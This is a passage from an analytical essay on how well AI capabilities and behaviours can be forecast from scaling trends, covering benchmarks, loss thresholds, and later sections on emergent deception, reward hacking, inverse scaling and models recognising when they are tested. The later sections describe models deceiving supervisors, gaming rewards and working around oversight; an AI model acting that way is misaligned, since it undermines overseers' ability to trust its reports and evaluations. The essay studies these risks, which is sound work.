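Here y₀ is the lowest level, H is the height of the rise, and a and b set where it happens and how steep it is. To see whether the line holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, from mid-2024 or earlier to March 2025. They fitted the line to the models from one period and checked it on those from the next.

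| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable accuracy at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 42% | Stable |
| BBH | A mix of hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 54% | Kept rising |

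"Stable" means that the share of new models on or below the line stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a line that was much too high would have at most 100% of models on or below it and so miss by only two points. It also allows up to 4% of new models above the line, twice as many as intended. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. On a second measure, which also counts how far scores lie from the line, the sigmoid's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's.

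The results from newer models are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues tested models that were not on the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old lines still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again on competition maths.

Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to estimate the score that a 13-billion-parameter model could attain at different dates. Between the start and end of their data, the estimate rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The estimates are for a fixed model size but not a fixed amount of compute, so some of the gain may come from training small models on more data. A forecaster who looked only at parameter counts would have been badly wrong about both tests.

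Post-training probably explains part of the difference between tasks. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so post-training had little to add, but they were far below it on maths and instruction-following, which left much more room for new techniques to raise scores. BBH and MUSR also test reasoning, and their boundaries barely moved, so the difference is not simply that knowledge is predictable and reasoning is not.

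These results concern stability over time, not extrapolation to larger scales. Zhang and colleagues checked each line only within the range of compute that both periods shared. The study therefore supports a claim such as "a model of this size will probably still score no more than this next year", but not a forecast for a model larger than any in the data. They also acknowledge that a new kind of training method or architecture could raise the boundary. Their framework would detect this only after the new models existed, when too many of them scored above the line.

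### Do dangerous capabilities meet the conditions?

A forecast is most likely to succeed if someone names the task beforehand, a graded measure shows progress in small models, the increase in scale is small, and the training method stays the same. Few dangerous capabilities clearly meet all four conditions.

Developers can name the obvious dangers, such as attacks on computer networks or help with biological weapons, but a graded measure is harder to find. For network attacks, testers can count completed steps, as AISI did, though the count is only a rough guide to success. For biological weapons, the most informative tests are trials that measure how much a model helps people, but these are too slow to repeat on a series of small models. A multiple-choice biology test is much quicker, but it measures knowledge instead of practical help and again raises the problem of the wrong options.

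Finetuning small models could help forecast abilities they lack, but it requires examples of the task. Snell and colleagues often needed at least a few hundred. That many examples are easy to get for school maths but hard to get for successful attacks on company networks, and models finetuned on such attacks might themselves be dangerous. Snell and colleagues also warn that finetuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

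How much warning a forecast gives depends on how fast compute grows. Kearns, using data from Epoch AI, estimates that training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. The table uses that rate to convert the published forecasts into time.

| Forecast | Step in compute | Time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Part of HumanEval (*GPT-4 Technical Report*) | 1,000 times | 3.6 years |
| Tests with several attempts (*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*) | About 100 times | 2.4 years |
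| MMLU take-off (Snell and colleagues) | 4.3 times | 9 months |
| CommonsenseQA take-off (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 times | 4 months |

Nine months might be enough to build some safeguards, but four months often won't be. The two longest forecasts apply to tasks on which small models already had measurable success. If pretraining compute grows more slowly than this, each step covers more time. But a larger share of progress may then come from new methods, which a forecast based on compute leaves out.

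That makes a constant training method the hardest condition to meet. Skill at hacking seems more likely to behave like competition maths than like exam knowledge, since it involves long chains of reasoning and has a lot of room to improve through post-training. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not test any dangerous capability, but it suggests that forecasts from older models would be too low.

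A developer can partly solve this problem by training a new set of small models with each new method and fitting the curves again, which is affordable at a thousandth of the cost of the main run. This could fail for techniques that help only large models, as chain-of-thought prompting seemed to in Wei and colleagues' data. The gains from such techniques may still be predictable. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weak models and predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones with school maths, though they again needed the stronger models' scores on other benchmarks.

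Refitting the curves also requires access to the new method, which developers often keep secret. Governments and outside researchers who don't know the method would have to rely on curves from older methods or wait to test the finished model.

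## What the record of frontier models shows

Outsiders have tested every major model since 2023. Their results show that broad averages of AI capability have risen fairly steadily since 2024, while some particular abilities, such as hacking and learning an unfamiliar game, have improved much faster. This fits the idea that overall progress is predictable even when particular advances are surprising. But few people recorded their predictions in advance, so it is hard to say how many of the surprises a careful forecaster would have missed.

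### Averages

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's method assumes that a model's success rate on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability a and the benchmark's difficulty d:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here k sets how steeply success rises on that benchmark. Epoch estimates all these quantities together, so it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share few useful tests.

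GPT-4 scored 125.8 on its release in March 2023 and led for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. From September 2024, the records were set by reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that scores rose by about 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among other models. From GPT-5 to Astra, the rise was about 16 points a year.

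Even this average has not risen at a constant rate. A new post-training method made it rise faster. Someone who expected 6 points a year after o1-mini would have predicted about 149 for September 2026, which is 18 points too low, or more than a year of progress at the actual rate. Progress is also uneven over short periods. The record rose by 6 points in the three months after o1-mini, then by only 2 in the next three and a half months. The estimates are also imprecise. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, and five points is about four months of progress.

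How steady the trend looks depends partly on the units. An index that ranked the models in the same order but spaced them differently would turn the straight line into a curve, just as a different scoring method can remove a jump.

An index can rise steadily while scores on any one test rise steeply. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope, k, of 0.3. A model with an ability of 150 gets 5% of it right, and a model with an ability of 165 gets 82%. If ability grows by 15 points a year, that rise takes a year of ordinary progress. A forecaster who knew the benchmark's difficulty could have predicted the rise, but the difficulty is hard to estimate before some model scores clearly above zero.

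METR's time horizon, another average, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024, so this trend had changed pace too. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is only about a month of progress.

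The bigger problem is that METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the strongest models. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but for Claude Mythos Preview it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks don't reliably measure longer ones. So we can't tell from this measure whether the strongest models of 2026 kept to the trend.

Critics also doubt that the horizon measures one thing. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the 107 software problems that METR first used but rejects ranking them by how long people take. One of them, a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Whether or not he is right, a model with a 16-hour horizon will manage some 16-hour tasks and fail others, and the average does not show which.

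### Abilities that outran the averages

AISI reported in May 2026 that two models had "substantially exceeded" its trend lines for how well models carry out cyber tasks on their own. This is the clearest surprise in the record, because the results could be compared with an explicit trend. Two models are too few to show whether cyber skill is now improving faster or made a single large step.

A broken trend also doesn't prove that nobody could have forecast the ability. A line drawn through past results over time leaves out most of what a developer knows about its next model, including the model's compute and loss and how well smaller versions did on the component skills. AISI's result shows that extrapolating over time failed, but it doesn't test the better methods that Ruan, Snell and their colleagues developed.

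ARC-AGI-3 shows the sharpest rise. It is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, both on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

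The rise looks less abrupt on a different scale. The log-odds of a score p are

ln(p / (1 − p))

which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale the scores were −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September, a gain of roughly one unit a month throughout. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the March and July scores would have predicted a September score in the low to mid 60s, which is about right.

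This calculation uses three results, by models from two companies, on a scale chosen after the outcome was known. It also depends on the July score, because in March a forecaster had only one result, close to zero, and could not estimate the slope. Epoch's index would not have helped much, since it rose only about 6 or 7 points over the same period and nobody knew how much a gain of that size would change scores on the new test. A reasonable forecast became possible in July, six weeks before Astra, once the ability had begun to appear.

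Benchmark results also reflect a selection effect, because researchers design new benchmarks around tasks that current models fail, so scores often start near zero. Once a benchmark is public, developers can also work on it directly. A steep rise on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that capabilities in general are improving surprisingly than a steep rise on a randomly chosen test.

Elicitation is another source of forecasting error. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A forecast that exactly predicted the first score would have underestimated what the same model could score with better software by 37 points.

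### OpenAI's loss figures

Benchmarks quickly become outdated, so OpenAI has proposed tracking loss instead. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki reported the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 as part of an argument for shared limits on development. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training. OpenAI had already judged GPT-4.5 by its loss on held-out internal code, according to Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning software.

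The table gives the figures that Pachocki links to abilities. The middle column, e^(−L), is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token.

| Loss | Probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki names |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
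| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, not specified |

The mathematics row is the most informative. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. The ability therefore cannot have gone unnoticed in earlier models simply because nobody had tested for it.

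In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 published models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is much less certain than that of the first.

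The choice between these lines greatly affects a safety plan. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach 0.70 in about five months at the newer rate and in nearly three years at the older one. A developer that planned in 2025 for the older rate would have expected to have years to prepare for whatever comes between 0.70 and 0.68.

The break is consistent with scaling laws, which do not predict dates. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the work. Someone inside OpenAI who knew the research and investment plans might have predicted the acceleration, but outsiders could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the flat years. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the new figures as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped improving models.

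Loss and average capability also moved at different times. Epoch's index rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while OpenAI's loss changed little, and 17 more from GPT-5 to Astra, as the loss began to fall quickly. But the index rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra, so a sevenfold increase in the pace of pretraining had hardly any visible effect on average capability. Either post-training contributed less after pretraining sped up, or the index is not sensitive to the gains from lower loss.

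### Did the abilities come with the loss?

Pachocki describes the abilities as emerging from progress on this one number. That is a stronger claim than his figures can support.

OpenAI matched abilities to losses after it had seen both. Since both improved over the same years, matching abilities to release dates or spending on chips would produce "thresholds" in the same way. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the correlation arises because everything in AI keeps improving.

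The pairing also depends on when an ability counts as present. Pachocki credits GPT-4 with productive chain-of-thought reasoning, but Wei and colleagues had found that chain-of-thought prompting helped models well before GPT-4. Someone who counted the first measurable benefit would put the threshold at a higher loss than someone who waited for reliable reasoning. The threshold for fluent conversation also depends on what counts as fluent, since conversation probably improved gradually.

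A better test is to compare models with similar losses, which should have similar abilities if loss determines ability. OpenAI's models don't fit this prediction. thezvi points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He also notes that GPT-4.5 and the much newer GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it appeared in February 2025, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

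Pachocki could reply that GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 had latent abilities that OpenAI did not yet know how to elicit. This could be true, but it makes the claim much harder to test. If an ability that appears only after new post-training counts as having been latent in the old base model, poor elicitation can always explain a failure at a given loss.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by applying its current post-training to several old base models with different losses and giving them all the same tests. If the models above some loss kept failing however they were post-trained, and those below it succeeded, that would be good evidence for a threshold. Du and colleagues found such thresholds in base models and checked the general relationship between loss and performance on two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia. But they trained all their own models on the same mixture of text, while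 OpenAI changed its methods repeatedly between GPT-3.5 and its latest models.

The claim about 0.68 to 0.70 has a different weakness, which is that it could hardly fail. Pachocki writes that he does not know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them, so almost any impressive new skill would fit. His remark about AI research is more specific because it gives an ability and a date. He thinks models could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027, though "conceivably" leaves room for this not to happen.

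### Microsoft's models on the same test

Microsoft has provided the only comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its own base models on the same held-out code, using the same tokenizer. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses of 0.878 for MAI-1 Base and 0.819 for its successor, MAI-2 Base. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, described MAI-2 Base as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

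The older model is the more useful comparison for now because, according to Lockwood, Microsoft has already finetuned it into its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. The base model's loss of 0.878 is lower than GPT-4's 0.91, and GPT-5.2's was close to GPT-4's, so by this measure Microsoft started from a base about as good as GPT-5.2's, or slightly better. Yet The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged from the published benchmarks that MAI-Thinking-1 was roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and described Microsoft as playing catch-up on reasoning. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had better post-training.

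It is too early to tell whether MAI-2 matches GPT-5.6 Sol. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported that when Microsoft announced MAI-2 on 15 October, the model was still in post-training and Microsoft had published comparisons only with open-weight rivals. MAI-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. Microsoft trained it for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors.

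A month later, Microsoft AI made larger claims in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). It announced a coding model with 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and a small security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, that beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark called CyberGymE2E at less than 2% of the cost per task. These are the company's own results. The security model may not be built on MAI-2 Base, and a specialised model can win on one benchmark while being far weaker in general. If other testers confirmed the security model's score and its base model had a loss well above Astra's, that would be strong evidence against a loss threshold for at least some cyber skills.

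Even if MAI-2 and Sol matched closely, they would be only partly independent evidence, because Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Models from companies that share less might have different abilities at the same loss.

### Did the cyber gains come below 0.8?

Microsoft's figures also help to check Pachocki's claim about cybersecurity. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman told employees in October that Microsoft had a base model that was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained with a quarter of the compute. If he meant MAI-2 and was comparing losses, as seems likely, Sol's base has a loss slightly above 0.819. His later phrase, "in the same ballpark", would also fit a loss slightly below 0.819.

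OpenAI's cyber warnings began before Sol. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability. Cotra and Denain place the start of the rapid fall in loss in the same month, so this model's loss was probably still above 0.8. In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical". Astra's date makes it likely that its loss was below 0.8. If it was, Pachocki is right about the largest step, but he is wrong if he means that serious cyber ability began only below that loss.

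The best independent evidence on hacking comes from Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack, but Anthropic had not published comparable losses for it by the end of November 2026. thezvi has called on the company to publish them, though he suspects that securities rules prevented it from doing so before mid-December because it had just listed on the stock market. Without those losses, the cyber threshold at 0.8 rests on one company's models and that company's judgement of which cyber abilities count as transformative.

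### Problems with the measurements

Some of the pattern in OpenAI's losses could come from how the company measured them. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

One possible cause is a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and OpenAI moved to another, o200k, with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer predictions to make, but each is harder, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is just as good. Suleyman suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead:

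bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.91 per token, but the older one's tokens average 3.6 bytes and the newer one's 3.8 (these lengths are invented). The older model's loss is then 0.365 bits per byte and the newer one's is 0.346, an improvement of about 5% that the loss per token doesn't show. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, models may have improved during some of the flat period after GPT-4. But the switch came with GPT-4o, in 2024, so it cannot explain why the loss began to fall faster in February 2026.

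Changes in training data could affect the results for the later period. Pachocki warns in a footnote that, given what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general abilities. The same reasoning applies to newer models. If OpenAI had put more code into its training data in 2026, the loss on company code would have fallen without an equal gain on other subjects. Comparing losses on several kinds of text would help show whether this happened.

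Pachocki concedes that losses are hard to compare across companies, that they leave out advances made after pretraining, that nobody knows how low they can go, and that they don't correspond directly to any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

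Equal steps in loss are hard to interpret because the floor is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.30, but 37% if it is 0.60. With the exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues' fit implies for general text, the fall would take about twice the compute in the first case and about 14 times in the second. We therefore can't tell from the list of past thresholds whether a step of 0.06 is an ordinary improvement or a very large one.

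### How strong is the evidence of surprise?

The record moderately supports the claim that average capability rises smoothly. Epoch's index has risen smoothly for two years, across several companies and changes of method. But it rose more slowly before that, growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, and the pace of change in OpenAI's loss shifted sevenfold within a few months. An average can therefore guide planning a year ahead, with wide margins, but it gives little protection against the next change in method.

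Good evidence shows that particular abilities can depart from the trend. AISI's results show this for hacking, where the consequences for safety are serious. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose far and fast, but the way researchers select new benchmarks makes this weaker evidence. OpenAI's list of thresholds is the weakest evidence, because the company drew it up after the fact and models with similar losses have differed widely in ability.

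The record mostly shows simple extrapolations failing. It provides little evidence about more careful methods, because hardly anyone applied them in advance and published the result. It therefore falls short of supporting the first premise of the argument against relying on forecasts, which concerns what nobody could have forecast. Still, a developer that planned its cyber safeguards around an average would have been late, whether or not a better forecast was possible.

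OpenAI's next models could provide a better test of forecasting. Before any model reaches a loss of 0.70, OpenAI and outside forecasters could publish a list of abilities, the score they expect on each, and the results from smaller models that they based each forecast on. They could then test the finished model for those abilities and search it for others. If the listed abilities appeared roughly on schedule and the search found nothing important missing from the list, this would support forecasting much more strongly than anything in the record so far. A dangerous ability that nobody had listed would count heavily against forecasting.

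## Does the argument extend from abilities to behaviour?

The second step of the case against relying on forecasts applies to behaviour as well as abilities. People worry, for example, that larger models will deceive users, exploit flaws in their rewards or recognise when they are being tested. Some trends in behaviour have reversed as models grew, so extrapolating from small models can get even the direction wrong. Researchers did anticipate some of these kinds of behaviour before they had much evidence of them, and one statistical method predicts a finished model's rare failures fairly well. But there is no reliable way to predict the scale at which a new model will start to behave differently.

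### What a model can do and what it tends to do

An ability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. A tendency is how often it does something in ordinary use. A chatbot that can write a convincing lie but does so in only one conversation in 100,000 has the ability but only a weak tendency.

A model's abilities limit how it can behave. For example, it cannot fool an expert unless it can write something the expert would believe. But a tendency can change while the ability stays the same. If post-training rewards flattery, a model may flatter people more often without getting any better at it. A developer can therefore use a correct forecast of an ability to judge how bad the matching behaviour could get, but not how common it will be.

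Tendencies are also harder to rule out. A single success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but good behaviour in testing can't prove that it never behaves badly. If a model deceived people in 0.3% of conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would still have about a 5% chance of finding no deception. If the model then had a million conversations a day, it would deceive people in about 3,000 of them.

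A lower loss is not enough to predict how a model will behave, because a model that predicts internet text well has to predict misinformation and bad reasoning as well as good arguments.

### Steinhardt's argument about deception

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), Steinhardt uses two principles to explain how a bad behaviour could be absent in small models and present in large ones. First, if a capability would help lower the training loss, it will probably appear in future models, even if current ones show little of it. Second, as models grow and train on more and better data, complex strategies tend to replace simple ones. His example of the second principle is chain-of-thought reasoning, which helped only large models.

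He then applies this to models that learn from human ratings. By deception he means fooling or manipulating the human supervisor instead of doing the task, because doing so earns at least as much reward. This definition does not require the model to intend anything. The argument has three premises:

1. Training sometimes rewards misleading answers at least as much as honest ones.
2. Misleading people without getting caught takes abilities that grow with scale, such as working out what a person knows and is likely to check.
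3. Raters punish blatant deception heavily when they catch it, so it doesn't pay until the model is very good at it.

If all three hold, blatant deception could stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Suppose an honest answer earns a reward h, undetected deception earns d and detected deception earns c. Deception pays on average if its chance of success p satisfies

p > (h − c) / (d − c)

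In Steinhardt's example, raters use a scale from 1 to 7, and a model gets 6 for not trying, 6.5 for succeeding and 1 for failing. The threshold is 5/5.5, or about 91%, so a model whose success rate rises from 90% to 92% should switch from never trying to always trying.

Steinhardt expects the real change to be less abrupt, because the chance of success varies between questions. Suppose that chance is spread evenly over a range of 20 percentage points, and the model deceives whenever deception is worthwhile. If the average chance is 80%, the model never deceives. It deceives on about 20% of questions when the average is 85%, and on about 45% when it is 90%, so a modest gain in skill would still produce a large change in behaviour.

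The first premise has good evidence in mild cases. Steinhardt cites work by Perez and colleagues, who found that sycophancy, or repeating a user's views back to them, appeared only in larger models, including base models not trained on human ratings. The models also gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated. But training on human ratings doesn't always make models less truthful. In other experiments, it made them less likely to repeat common misconceptions.

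The second premise is also plausible, since models have become much better at the component skills. Steinhardt himself warns against reading too much into one part of the early evidence, because researchers had designed some of the tests to fool smaller models.

The third premise is the weakest, because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model tries. A model that learned early on that blatant lies fail may stop telling them, and training would then have no chance to reward them once they could succeed. A sudden change could happen only if the model still lied occasionally or carried over habits from milder deception. Raters penalise milder deception, such as flattery, only lightly when they notice it, so it has no high threshold to cross and could grow gradually, which would give developers some warning.

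Steinhardt makes a similar argument about optimisation, by which he means choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences. Predicting text about people with plans should teach a model something about planning, and reinforcement learning could then turn that skill towards earning reward. He thought it more than 50% likely that both deception and optimisation would lead future models to exploit their rewards. He also acknowledged that a useful capability might not appear, because the loss might level off first or other capabilities might lower it instead.

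He named the behaviours, explained why they might appear, and concluded that emergent risks "can be concretely predicted in at least some cases". This forecast counts against the view that nobody can foresee dangerous behaviour. But he gave no scale or date at which the behaviours would start, and a developer would need one to schedule safeguards.

### Trends that change direction

Some of the clearest evidence that behaviour is hard to extrapolate comes from a contest. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries, tested them on several families of models, and gave awards to 11. They suggest four causes:

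- Larger models rely more on memorised text. Told to write a quotation that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" but ends in "heavy", they were more likely to finish it the usual way.
- They imitate human mistakes more closely. Given "if John has a pet, he has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", larger models more often rejected the valid conclusion that John has no pet.
- They do an easier task in place of the intended one. Asked what a beagle is not, they overlooked the "not" and chose "dog".
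- They pick up misleading patterns from the examples in the prompt.

Many of these trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same tasks on PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance first fell with size and then rose again. It kept falling on four and improved throughout on one. For the six tasks, extending the downward trend would have given the wrong direction. At the rate training compute has grown since 2017, a fivefold increase takes about ten months.

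Despite the reversal, the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest on several of the tasks. GPT-4 was almost perfect at the reasoning task about John's pets, but did worse than every GPT-3 model at changing the ending of a famous phrase.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that a "distractor" task explains the U-shape. Small models can do neither the distractor nor the real task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor and consistently give the wrong answer. Large models can do the real task. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work on questions with two options, assuming that a model answers correctly if it can do the real task, answers wrongly if it can do only the distractor, and otherwise guesses.

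| Model | Can do the distractor | Can do the real task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 5% | 24% |
| Large | 95% | 30% | 32% |
| Very large | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Both skills improve at every step, but accuracy falls by half before it recovers. A forecaster who measured the two skills separately might have predicted the turn. Wei, Kim and colleagues caution that this would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks could affect each other. They also did not test their explanation experimentally.

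Trends can also turn for the worse, which matters more for safety. In one of the contest's tasks, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Models got better at this up to about 10^21 FLOP of training compute, then got worse because they began to follow those instructions. This resembles the pattern Steinhardt describes, since the unwanted behaviour depends on instruction-following, an ability that small models lack. Tests on models below 10^21 FLOP would have suggested that the problem was going away. However, the trend depended on the prompt. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one worked example, PaLM's performance recovered at the largest size.

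Most of the contest's tasks reveal mistakes rather than harmful tendencies. McKenzie and colleagues awarded no prizes in the two higher tiers, partly because many entries did not adequately show that failing the task would have serious real-world consequences.

Similar effects persist in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, in families that include models of up to 405 billion parameters. These problems make up 4% to 11% of each benchmark. Some could be flukes, because the problems were selected for showing this result, although the pattern recurs across several model families. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models get less accurate when they spend more computation reasoning about an answer. A forecast based only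 on training compute would miss this effect.

### Does reward hacking grow with scale?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want, for example by writing an answer that looks right to a grader but is wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities", because every reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want and a more capable model is better at finding where the two differ.

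Two experiments from 2022 that Steinhardt cites give more mixed evidence. Pan and colleagues found that reward hacking emerged when they gave reinforcement-learning agents larger networks, more training or finer control over their actions. Gao and colleagues found that hacking increased with more optimisation against a learned reward, but it followed smooth scaling laws, so at least some reward hacking can be forecast.

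In other settings, reward hacking declines with model size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for models that handle both images and text. With the better of two reward designs, the largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. With the worse design, the reward favoured wrong answers on average at every size. A developer could therefore see hacking decline with scale and still have a problem that only a better reward would fix.

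Remedies may not carry over to larger models either. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines models with known bad habits that were trained to make their outputs agree more with one another. In models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, this training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced reward hacking in none of ten runs and increased it by 23% on average. If the success rate were still 58%, ten independent runs would all fail about once in 6,000 tries, but these runs used only two versions of one model, so they are not fully independent. The same training also had better effects on two other bad habits at the larger size.

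The direction of the trend thus depends on the reward, the task and the training method. The survey's general claim may be right about how much harm hacking could do, since a more capable model does more important work, but it is not a reliable guide to how often hacking will occur.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

In 2023 McKenzie and colleagues thought that models' inability to tell when people were monitoring them was one reason nobody had yet found models that behaved well only under observation. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is therefore important to track. Using it to behave better in tests than in use would be a behavioural tendency. Researchers have since reported that models work around human oversight in some experiments.

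Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for this ability inside open-weight models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, a simple detector applied to a model's internal activity. To build it, they ran 203 pairs of prompts through a model and took the average difference in activity between the prompt in each pair that suggested a test and the one that suggested ordinary use. They then checked how well this difference separated the two kinds of prompt in a new set of 400.

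The result is a score called AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Chaudhary and colleagues report that the score's distance from 0.5 rises with model size as a power law, and suggest that developers could use this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. If they are right, evaluation awareness would be a good example of a worrying property that people can predict.

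There is little evidence for the law. The paper reports a total of 15 models but lists only ten in the four families it kept, and the largest Gemma model did not fit the pattern. The paper also left out the Qwen family, whose scores did not rise with size, because other researchers had found signs that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmark questions.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested Qwen again and compared more sizes within each family. He used the same kind of probe and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. The table gives some of his results.

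| Model | Parameters | Probe score (0.5 is guessing) | Correct when asked (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

As model size increases, probe scores rise and fall in Qwen and decline in Gemma 2. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the reason for leaving Qwen out.

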